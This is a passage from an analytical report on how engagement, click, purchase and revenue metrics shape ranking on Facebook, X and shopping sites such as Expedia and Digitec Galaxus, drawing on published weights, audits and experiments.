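The first figure is small whether it means a relative increase of 0.5% or an increase of half a percentage point. If 20% of people are normally at the highest level, the share would rise to 20.1% in the first case and 20.5% in the second. If the survey split people evenly between the two feeds, it would probably have detected a difference of about 0.9 percentage points in the answers to a yes-or-no question. A large average effect in either direction is therefore unlikely. Some people could still have gained while others lost, and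 neither measurement covers the effect on news and politics that critics complained about.

In a separate test that year, Facebook replaced most of its engagement ranking with something close to a chronological feed. Cunningham reports that after ten days people were spending 3% less time on Facebook, and time spent was still falling, while MSI was down by about 20%. The larger drop in MSI means that a team could report large gains in MSI while people's overall use of Facebook hardly changed. It doesn't prove reward hacking, because a system usually has its largest effect on the measure it optimises.

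Views of political posts fell by about 15% in the same test, which suggests that ranking had been promoting politics. In the three-month experiment of 2020, however, a chronological feed raised the political share of what people saw on Facebook by 15%. The company's corrections in between may have turned a ranking that favoured politics into one that held it back. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the 2018 feed kept some ranking rules that the 2020 feed dropped, and the 2018 result is a number of views while the 2020 result is a share.

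Facebook's 2018 objective was designed to bring friends together, but it did not keep friends' posts at the centre of the feed. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in an antitrust case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. According to his opinion, people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' posts. They spent most of the rest on video, much of it from accounts they did not follow, though they may prefer this mix.

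That same month, a filing by plaintiffs suing social media companies made public an internal Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. The study compared using Facebook with not using it, so even a sound result would not show whether ranking by MSI was better or worse than another ranking.

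### X: published weights and a turn towards reading time

Of the three companies, only X has published its weights. Twitter released its code in March 2023, and Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* lists that year's weights. The table compares them with the weights from August 2026.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
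| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | 13.5 | 20 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Each second spent viewing the post | none | 0.004 |

The 2023 formula also gave 75 points to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, 150 times the weight of a like, so it relied heavily on the assumption that conversation is a sign of value.

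Even published weights can be confusing. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, wrote that a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. That is twice the figure in the table. Twitter may have halved the weight in between. Arvind Narayanan noted in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the company had already updated the file once since the release. Twitter kept the weights separate from the code so that it could adjust them often, and anyone using the published figures had to trust that they were still current.

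Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X did not, according to Social Media Today. The company published a new version in January 2026. Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" driven since the previous November. In the documentation, X wrote that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its rules of thumb, and that a model based on Grok, its sister company's language model, now used each user's history to learn what was relevant.

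People still set the weights, but X's January documentation did not give their values. It listed the 15 predicted actions, gave the formula, and stated that actions such as likes and reposts raised a post's score while blocks, mutes and reports lowered it. This is not enough to work out a ranking. In the earlier example, the quarrelsome post outscored the calm one by 0.123 to 0.077 under the August 2026 weights. If the weight on replies were 2 instead of 5, which would also fit everything X disclosed in January, the calm post would score higher, by 0.047 to 0.033.

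Social Media Today reported that X had "boosted" viewing time and video in the new system, but the January documentation lists both signals without giving weights that could confirm a boost. When critics attacked the code, Musk replied, "Yes, the algorithm sucks".

Kumari reports that X's August 2026 release included the previously missing weights and was 10 to 15 times larger than the one before it, and that X let outside specialists review the code before publication. X also began a pilot in which some users can see whether a label on their account or posts limits their reach. Outsiders can use the release to check X's calculations, but they can't reproduce anyone's feed because the trained models' predictions for a given user depend on data they don't have.

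#### Replies, quarrels and bait

X has had to correct the reply weight repeatedly. Under the 2023 weights, the quarrelsome post would have scored 0.351 and the calm one 0.148, a wider gap than in 2026. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, acknowledged a related problem in July 2026, saying that X had not been giving enough prominence to people who follow each other. This made the replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", he said, as Engadget reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

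The August code appears to contain part of the remedy. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an original post earns 15 extra points for a predicted reply if its author and the user follow each other. The bonus is multiplied by the chance of a reply, so it mainly favours friends whom the user is likely to answer. It resembles Facebook's adjustment for close relationships and has a similar weakness, because friends can also argue in their replies.

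According to Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, X added its labels for reply, share and click bait on 19 November but left them switched off. By early December, X's software was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed. Another label, for "fast reply spam", at first caught people who were answering someone who had replied to them. X exempted such answers in December, though Mick says that a week earlier X's own test had required the label to apply to them.

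He also found a rule, built but not switched on, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes. In the code, this is called "negativity". According to Cunningham, platforms often demote a pattern of engagement because it tends to accompany harmful posts, a practice he finds odd. Feeding the pattern into a classifier that looks for the harmful posts themselves would be more efficient, but companies don't want to be seen judging content. A rule based on reposts would also demote a missing-person appeal, which people share without liking.

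The weight on "not interested" went in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, which Mick reads as a tougher penalty. The penalty became heavier relative to replies between mutual followers, which stayed at 20 points, but lighter relative to likes, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" cancelled 86 likes of equal probability in August and 79 in December. Bookmarks had a weight of zero, although participants in the 2024 workshop named them among the actions that tend to deserve a higher weight.

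#### Reading time

Twitter's 2023 formula did not appear to include a prediction of whether a user would pause on a post, which Narayanan welcomed. He argued that ranking by such involuntary signals promotes trashy material that people can't help staring at, even if they would never repost it.

X had dropped that restraint by January 2026, when pausing was on its list of predicted actions. By August, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score. This weight can matter even though a reply's is 5, because predicted replies are rare and every post takes some time to view. Ten seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. In the example above, the calm post would overtake the quarrelsome one if X expected the user to spend about 12 seconds longer on it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that such calculations compare weights, not users' behaviour, since the effect on a real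 feed also depends on how the model scales its predictions.

Musk announced the new viewing-time model in October 2026, together with a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read in full. The retrieval model could matter more than it seems to, because posts it misses never receive a ranking score.

Viewing time and reading to the end also favor different posts. Tom's Guide points out in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that a long post can collect more seconds, whereas a short one is easier to finish. A careful explanation might do well on both measures, but so might an outrageous claim or a story that withholds its ending. YouTube faced the same choice in 2012, but its viewers had to click on a video before they could watch it, while posts on X appear without being chosen, so the time spent on them may be even less deliberate.

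It is too early to say what the change has done. Musk claimed record usage but gave no evidence that the new models, rather than X's other changes, were responsible, and IBTimes UK notes that he didn't establish whether the new models had reached all users. In January, when Bier said that new users were spending more time on X, outside estimates showed overall use declining. X has published no satisfaction results alongside any of these changes. The feed has a place for a survey in its twelfth slot, but nothing published so far shows that the answers affect the ranking.

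### Mechanism, motive and cause

Case reports are good evidence of how ranking metrics change behavior. Outsiders could have guessed that scoring a comment at 30 points would reward arguments, but Peretti's message and the Polish party's estimate show that people changed what they posted for that reason. Code is even better evidence on narrow points, because anyone can check that X counted a predicted reply for more than a like, and by how much.

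They can also establish the order of events, which sometimes rules out an explanation. Facebook's staff reported the problem with angry reactions in 2019, and the weight did not reach zero until September 2020, so ignorance can't explain the last part of the delay. The order is less helpful when a company changes several things at about the same time. X changed its reply labels, its "not interested" penalty and its viewing-time model within about two months, so any of them could have caused a rise or fall in complaints that winter.

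Inferring motive from internal documents requires more care. Staff writing to colleagues have less reason than a press office to flatter the company, and the leaked documents revealed a concern about falling engagement that Zuckerberg's announcement had left out. But employees also write memos to win arguments. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers for the plaintiffs showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. He testified that the company had since changed its approach. Although the emails are strong evidence of the goal at that time, they reveal little about what any ranking formula contained ten years later.

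These cases show the size of an effect only where a company ran an experiment and the result became public. The known results are also a skewed sample. Haugen chose documents that she thought showed harm, companies announce changes that worked, and newspapers are unlikely to report a change that made no difference.

After a fatal attack in Britain in the summer of 2024, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X while rioters attacked mosques and refugee shelters. Amnesty International (2025) analysed X's published code and concluded that the design of the ranking had played a central role in spreading the claims. This is plausible because the code gave replies a high weight and the false posts attracted many of them. But the claims would have spread to some extent in any feed, and the code isn't enough to determine how much the ranking added. Measuring that requires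 comparing what people saw with what they would have seen under a different ranking. Outside researchers have since attempted such comparisons on X with audits and experiments.

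## Independent audits of X's feed

To judge a feed's ranking, researchers need to know which posts it selected, which it left out, and what users wanted. Two teams have collected this information without access to X's internal systems, one in 2023, when the site was still called Twitter, and the other in 2024.

### Ranked by engagement or newest first

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults in February 2023 through a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their personalised feed and covered the page while it did so. At the same time, the team fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed.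 The two lists shared 2.35 posts on average.

Participants then rated the posts from both lists in random order. For each post, they judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author was, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it, answering yes, no or indifferent. If they considered a post political, they said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side and how it changed their view of the left and the right. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which limits cherry-picking of results.

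In total, 806 people completed 1,730 surveys, because each person could take part up to four times. (Immorlica and colleagues used the same surveys.) The preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the average answers:

| Measure | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all posts (0 = not at all, 4 = extremely) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
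| Author's anger, political posts | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all posts | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political posts | 1.04 | 1.19 | +0.38 |
| Share of posts hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wants to see such posts, all posts (−1 = no, 1 = yes) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such posts, political posts | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The last column can make them look larger than they are, because it measures them against the variation in people's average answers, which is much smaller than the variation between single posts. The 0.47 for authors' anger is about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. The engagement-ranked posts also made readers feel worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Readers felt a little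 happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. For political posts, the ranking was therefore associated with more use and with posts that people wanted less, which fits the definition of reward hacking. Across the feed as a whole, users got slightly more of what they said they wanted. Subtracting "no" answers from "yes" answers gives a score of about 53 per 100 posts, up from about 51. That is a small gain for an elaborate system compared with one that doesn't try to find good posts.

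The participants were younger and more left-leaning (77%) than Twitter users in general, but most of the political effects appeared on both the left and the right. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweet authors' emotions and hostility, with similar results. A separate audit by Bouchaud and others at around the same time found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional posts than a chronological feed did.

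Predicted engagement may not explain all of the difference. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same data by account, after matching the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's posts appeared in the chronological lists of 94 of these 376 people and in the engagement-ranked lists of 179. The preprint cites a report from that month in the newsletter Platformer that Musk had created a special system to show people his posts first. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility under the ranking, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for Musk's replies and reposts, accounts' verification status and how they posted. Accounts that posted more agitating material also gained visibility, as one would expect if engagement drove the ranking.

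### Ranking the same posts by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the roughly 18 different posts that person had rated. They scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. They had not registered this analysis in advance.

The new list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-ranked list, both in the posts and in readers' reactions to them. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it left out posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the lists.

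A user who dislikes insults may therefore get a calmer feed that still contains insults aimed at their political opponents. This result differs from an earlier finding on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion. They found that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people what they want won't remove it.

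Milli and colleagues reduced the problem with a small change to the method, breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts. The list then contained far fewer attacks, and readers did not see more of their own side than in the other feeds. Suppose a user says yes to 12 of 18 posts, and two of those 12 attack the other party. Choosing ten of the 12 at random keeps 1.7 of the attacks on average, while breaking ties against hostility removes both and still fills the list with posts the user wanted.

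The exercise shows which posts would rank highest if a platform had the signal for every post and ranked by it. A real platform would have to predict most of the answers. It would also choose from thousands of posts, which might include civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see. In the experiment, the ranking under test had already selected about half of the available posts.

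### Do promoted posts match users' values?

The second team asked people about their values instead of about particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their algorithmic "For You" feed.

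Participants stated their priorities among the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. Epstein and colleagues then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would be promoted into the For You feed. They compared these effects with participants' priorities using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

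Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The correlation between users' values and the values the ranking promoted was −0.15. The ranking favoured posts expressing rule-following, societal security and tradition, and demoted those expressing caring, dependability and concern for nature. The table gives the correlations with users' own values by party.

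| What the researchers compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a pre-registered replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The negative figures describe how the ranking changes the mix of posts, and the feed itself may still match the user's values. Suppose 40 of every 100 posts from followed accounts express caring and 10 express tradition. If the ranking changes these to 36 and 14, it has demoted caring and promoted tradition, but the user still sees far more posts that express caring. The analysis also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the For You feed mixes in.

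Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university institute that partly funded the work, went further than the paper. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's results could support this only for replies, since likes and reposts aligned with users' values in both parties.

### How replies can raise unwanted posts

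Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but some of their replies are arguments. A model that predicts replies learns which posts each person tends to answer, and the ranking formula scores those posts higher regardless of what the reply is likely to say.

An invented user shows how this works. They like 10% of the posts that fit their values and reply to 0.5% of them. They like only 1% of the posts they reject but reply to 2%, usually to object. Counting only likes and replies, the scores under X's published weights are:

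| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights (0.5 and 13.5) | Score, August 2026 weights (0.5 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the user's values | 10% | 0.5% | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| One the user rejects | 1% | 2% | 0.275 | 0.105 |

The rejected post ranks first under both sets of weights, although the user is three and a half times as likely to engage with the other post. The order reverses only if a reply has a weight below 3, which is six times the weight of a like.

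Replies were just 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but they can still contribute much of the weighted total because each reply has a large weight. If all the other engagement were likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total at the 2023 reply-to-like weight ratio of 27 to 1, and about 42% at the 2026 ratio of 10 to 1.

An A/B test scored with the same weights would not reveal the problem. If rejected posts rose from 20 to 40 of every 100 that this user sees, likes would fall by 22% and replies would rise by about 38%. The total under the 2023 weights would rise by 21%, so the change would look like an improvement.

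Epstein and colleagues also suggest a feedback loop, in which showing people more posts they reject brings more replies, which lead the system to show still more. The example's assumptions are not enough to produce this loop. If the user keeps replying to 2% of rejected posts, an accurate model would not raise its prediction, however many such posts it shows. The share of rejected posts in the feed would keep growing only if the user became more argumentative, if creators supplied more provocative posts, or if a history full of angry replies pushed the prediction up.

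The evidence for the reply mechanism is thin. The data on participants' own behaviour cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were only about 65. The correlations for replies are close to zero in both parties, and slightly positive for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues write that their findings fit the theory and that future work must test it causally. Epstein put it more strongly in an interview quoted by Mint, saying that the algorithm "learns that you get outraged", though he also stressed that the study was observational.

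Even so, a near-zero correlation is a reason to doubt that replies deserve a heavy weight. The formula that Milli, Pierson and Garg proposed for choosing weights gives no weight to a behaviour that is equally common on wanted and unwanted posts. A platform could instead predict friendly and hostile replies separately. Suppose the invented user's replies are friendly 80% of the time on agreeable posts and 10% of the time on rejected ones. If only friendly replies earn the five points, the agreeable post scores 0.070 and the rejected one 0.015.

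To do this, the platform would have to classify what people write, and it would make mistakes with sarcasm and polite disagreement. It would also have to decide whether disagreement is bad. A person may enjoy arguing or think it important to correct a false claim, and the correction may help other readers. Someone's reply to a post that conflicts with their values is therefore weak evidence that they wish they had never seen the post.

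### Other explanations and other audits

The gap between the parties could arise without any feedback loop. Epstein and colleagues appear to have compared every user with a single set of promotion estimates, pooled across the sample. If X promoted tradition and security equally to everyone, the ranking would match Republicans' values better because Republicans tend to care more about those values. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that favoured widely popular posts could therefore produce the gap even if it did not use each user's replies.

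*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) offers some support for both accounts. AI agents operated accounts on X and compared the For You and Following feeds. The For You feed contained more right-leaning material for every type of user, which suggests a general tilt rather than a response to each person. But while toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed overall, they were 80% more common for left-leaning users and showed no significant increase for right-leaning ones, which fits the reply theory better.

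Neither of the two main studies randomly assigned people to a feed, so neither can show how a ranking affects people who use it over time. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political opinions more conservative. It had no significant effect on hostility between partisans or on wellbeing.

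More engagement thus brought no detectable gain in wellbeing. But wellbeing depends on far more than a social media feed, so people could have found the feed more or less satisfying without reporting any change. The lack of an effect on partisan hostility also suggests that the feelings Milli and colleagues recorded after single posts may not accumulate into lasting attitudes.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the baseline that both audits used. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, so posts from conservative accounts became 60% more common in their chronological feeds. Posts from followed accounts therefore already reflect earlier rankings, and an audit that uses them as a baseline may miss part of the ranking's influence.

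There is less evidence about replies on other platforms. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 10,000 posts over 11 months on Reddit's r/popular, a feed of trending posts. Posts with more comments stayed on the feed longer, and posts near the top attracted a higher proportion of undesired comments than posts lower down. This is consistent with the idea that a ranking can reward quarrels, but a high position could also attract bad comments by exposing a post to more strangers. The study did not measure whether readers wanted the posts.

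X's ranking has changed a great deal since both audits. X has moved to a Grok-based model and lowered the weight on most replies, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also lists Musk's announcement of a version with ten times as many parameters. The size of the effects in 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence about today's feed, though the reasoning about replies still applies wherever their weight is high.

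### Wanting a post and being glad of it

Both studies used what people say they want as the standard, which may differ from how satisfied they are on reflection. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted posts like the one they were shown, and people could answer from either appetite or better judgement. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that separated the two. People enjoyed recommendations based on their actual preferences more than those based on their ideal ones. However, they considered their time better spent with the recommendations based on ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again.

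Values are even less tied to any particular post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Epstein's, developed a method in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that labels the values in each post and re-ranks the feed by the weight a user gives each value. Epstein acknowledged to Stanford HAI that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes, the same risk that Milli and colleagues found with stated preferences.

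Part of the difficulty may come from scoring posts one at a time. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a news feed as a whole and considered its balance of perspectives. Someone might say yes to each of ten posts from their own side and still prefer a feed that included a few from the other, but a ranking that adds up answers about individual posts can't account for that preference.

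## Shopping sites: ranking by clicks, purchases or revenue

A bad purchase costs money, so most shoppers think harder before ordering something than before liking or answering a post. Shopping sites can log each step from click to order, which gives them several single metrics to choose from, mainly clicks, purchases and revenue. The evidence on how these metrics compare is much better up to payment than after it.

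### Clicks without bookings

By 2019 the travel site Booking.com had about 150 machine-learning models in use. Bernardi and colleagues (2019) reported in *150 successful machine learning models* that making a model more accurate did not always bring in more business. One reason they gave was over-optimising a proxy, as when a model raises clicks but not conversion. The risk may grow as models improve, since better models can end up "just driving clicks", according to the blog Machine Learning at Scale.

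A hotel recommender could raise clicks by suggesting hotels almost identical to the one on the screen. Guests might open several to compare them and then find it harder to choose. High prices may also lead to clicks without bookings. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, point out that a high price discourages people from buying but not from clicking, since clicking is free. A list ranked by clicks may therefore fill up with hotels that people enjoy looking at but can't afford.

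Booking.com judged its models by randomised trials that measured business results. Even conversion depends on more than the choice of hotels. When the company deliberately slowed its service, a response time about 30% longer reduced conversion by about 0.5%, so a model that chose better hotels but took longer to compute could lose a trial. These findings describe Booking.com as it was seven years ago, and they come from the company's summary of its own experience, not from a published test of clicks against conversion.

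### The Digitec Galaxus test

*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) reports such a test by Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer with more than 25 million products. The test used the block of "similar items" on each product's page. The block holds up to 16 products, but a desktop screen shows only four and a half at first, so the order determines which ones shoppers see first.

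To fill the block, the software finds products that people tend to view in the same sessions and removes any that are unavailable. The baseline group saw the remaining products in order of similarity. For each of the other three groups, a separate model re-sorted them by the predicted chance of a click, an addition to the basket, or an order. The three models were the same type and used the same inputs, such as price, ratings and past sales.

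Clicks are far more common than orders, so a click model normally has more data to learn from. Weiss and colleagues removed this advantage by training each model on three million displayed products from 12 weeks in early 2025. They used only blocks in which the relevant action occurred at least once, and the action made up 14% to 16% of each training set. The test ran for 12 days from 30 April 2025, with about 1.8 million displayed blocks per group.

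The basket and order models significantly increased basket additions, orders and sales value. The click model did not significantly increase any of the three, and it did not raise clicks either. The order model did best for the business. Its gain in sales value was more than five times the click model's, although it lost a small but statistically significant share of clicks.

The ratio of five is uncertain because the click model's gain was not clearly different from zero. If the gains were 0.2% and 1.1%, for example, the ratio would be 5.5, but if the click model's true gain were 0.4%, the ratio would be half that. The firmer result is that the basket and order models significantly outperformed the click model on additions to the basket, orders and sales value.

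The click model was not an example of reward hacking in the strict sense, because it did not raise clicks, the metric it was trained on. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, since ranking products by what people view together already captures much of what they click. On a site with a worse baseline ranking, a click model might well raise clicks, but this test can't show what would then happen to sales. The order model is better evidence of a conflict between the metrics, because it increased sales while reducing clicks. The drop in clicks need not have hurt anyone, since a shopper who finds the right lamp after opening one page instead of three has probably had a better visit.

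After similarity, the click model gave most weight to product ratings. The order model relied more on whether the shopper had seen the product before and how well it had sold in the previous 28 days. The click model used ratings only to predict clicks, so including them as an input doesn't amount to ranking by satisfaction.

The order model favoured products that shoppers had already seen, so some shoppers may have used the block to return to a product they would otherwise have found again through search. The sales gain may therefore overstate the benefit to the whole shop, because Weiss and colleagues measured sales value only per displayed block. About the same share of clicks in every group led to a product the shopper had not seen in the previous 14 days, which is some evidence against this concern, but that figure covers clicks rather than purchases.

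Earlier tests at the company had given consistent results across countries and most product types. Weiss and colleagues still don't claim a general rule, because all their shops share a similar layout and twelve days is too short to show seasonal effects. They add that a small shop with few orders may still have to learn from clicks.

The reported Digitec Galaxus results do not include returns or satisfaction. If the invented shop replaced product B with product A at the same price, a test like this one would record a 20% gain in sales value, although sales after returns would fall by about 12%. The Digitec Galaxus result therefore shows that conversion was a better target than clicks for the shop, but not that it is a safe target for shoppers.

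Most published tests also don't directly measure whether customers were satisfied. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, compares live tests on six other metrics: product page views, click-through rate, conversion, sales value, revenue and profit. The review includes another sign that clicks exaggerate success. In a three-day test from 2019, page views rose by 24% and the click-through rate by 14%, but sales value rose by less than 4%.

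### Revenue, bookings and welfare on Expedia

A shop that no longer ranks products by clicks can rank them by number of purchases or by revenue. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) compares these two goals with consumer welfare, an economist's estimate of how much shoppers gain. The figures below come from the March 2026 version.

The data cover 166,039 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. In about 30% of them, Expedia listed the hotels in random order, which separates the effect of a hotel's position from that of its quality.

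Moving a hotel up one place raised its chance of a booking by 0.008 percentage points on average. Moving it from the middle of the list to the top added about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.27%. Cheaper hotels gained more from moving up. With other features held at their average, the gain per place was 0.013 points for a hotel at the 10th percentile of price and about 0.0025 points for one at the 90th.

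A platform that earns a percentage of each sale must therefore weigh the number of bookings against their price. Suppose a $100 hotel and a $300 hotel compete for the higher of two places. Over 100,000 searches, the higher place brings the $100 hotel 13 extra bookings, worth $1,300, or the $300 hotel 2.5 extra bookings, worth $750. Putting the $100 hotel first is better for both bookings and revenue. If the $300 hotel gained 5 extra bookings instead, worth $1,500, putting it first would be better for revenue but worse for bookings.

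To find out how often they conflict, Greminger built a model of how people use the list:

1. The shopper sees the first hotel, including its price, stars and review score.
2. They then choose between scrolling to the next hotel, opening the page of one they have already seen, and stopping, either to book or to leave.
3. They take whichever action has the highest expected value, given that scrolling and opening pages each have a small cost.

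A hotel's utility is the sum of what the list reveals and what its own page reveals. Greminger estimated the preferences and costs that best explain the clicks and bookings in 11,467 randomly ordered searches. Revealing one more hotel costs the average shopper only about two cents in effort. Even so, many people stop early, because the next hotel is unlikely to be one they would book. Welfare is then

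welfare = expected utility of the final choice − cost of opening pages − cost of scrolling

There are too many possible orders to check them all, so Greminger used two approximate methods. One sorts hotels by how much a shopper would expect to gain from discovering them, and serves both welfare and bookings. The other aims to maximise revenue by filling the list from the bottom up. The table shows simulated changes relative to a random order.

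| | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for welfare and bookings | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Welfare per search | +$0.02 | +$0.11 | +$0.08 |
| Welfare per person who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Both new rankings beat Expedia's on revenue, bookings and welfare. Moving from the revenue ranking to the welfare ranking would cost the platform about 4% of its revenue, bring about 2% more bookings, and leave each person who books $2.90 better off. Greminger concludes that the choice of objective matters less than earlier research had suggested, and that a platform that wants to help consumers can aim for transactions, which are easier to measure than welfare.

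The agreement between bookings and welfare is not just a result of using one method for both. Greminger proves that the same order maximises both if a hotel's page reveals no quality differences that the list left out. Hotel pages do reveal some differences, notably in location, but on short lists, where a computer can check every order, the method came within 1% of the maximum number of bookings and within 0.16 cents of the maximum welfare.

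### How much revenue ranking costs shoppers

Two earlier studies of the same Expedia data found larger conflicts. Greminger reports that ranking hotels by consumer utility lowered revenue in three of four destinations in Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018). *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) found a ranking that beat Expedia's on both consumer surplus and revenue. It promoted "diamonds in the rough", hotels much better than their listings suggest. But maximising revenue favours products with high margins, and Greminger reports that the study's revenue-maximising ranking substantially reduced consumer welfare.

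The disagreement comes from the models. The earlier ones assume that shoppers see the whole list at once and find it harder to investigate hotels lower down. Greminger shows that a model of this type underestimates how much a high position raises bookings, and does not capture that cheap hotels gain more from it. The model therefore overstates how profitable it is to steer people towards expensive hotels. This is a good reason to prefer the newer estimates, although the older type of model fits the pattern of clicks better.

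A simulation by Heymann and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo also supports the view that revenue is the riskier goal. They generated 1,000 artificial shoppers and 100 products, and gave each shopper a maximum price for each product. A buyer's utility was this maximum minus the actual price. The table shows the results for one setting, with a recommender that took prices into account and could show each shopper one product.

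| Goal of the ranking | Average buyer utility | Average seller revenue | Shoppers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sales | 6.68 | 4.14 | 78% |
| Buyer utility | 6.59 | 4.08 | 75% |
| Seller revenue | 4.37 | 7.06 | 64% |

Ranking for sales gave buyers about as much utility as ranking for utility directly, but ranking for revenue reduced their utility by about a third. A version of the recommender trained without prices did not cause this loss, so the size of the conflict depends on how well the system estimates what people are willing to pay. It may also matter that these shoppers received only one recommendation, whereas someone browsing hotels can scroll past an expensive option.

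Ranking by purchases could be better for shoppers than Greminger's estimates imply, because those hold prices fixed and sellers may change their prices in response to the ranking. Eisfeld found that Expedia pushed hotels down the list when they charged more. In a simulation, this encouraged hotels to compete on price, which lowered prices by an average of €1.89 compared with a random order and benefited consumers. Evidence from another site suggests that platforms need not lose revenue by helping shoppers. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* (Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li, 2014) combined about a million Travelocity sessions with randomised experiments and found that ranking by consumer utility could significantly increase revenue.

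All the welfare estimates from real sites rely on revealed preference. Greminger infers a hotel's utility from clicks and bookings, without asking guests about their stay, so a hotel that sells well because of flattering photographs counts as a good hotel. This method builds in some agreement between bookings and welfare.

Bookings carry some information about earlier guests' stays, because shoppers read ratings. In the Expedia data, a review score one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a chance of booking about 0.06 percentage points higher, or roughly a fifth of the average chance. Ratings help only where reviews are honest and plentiful, and a new hotel has none.

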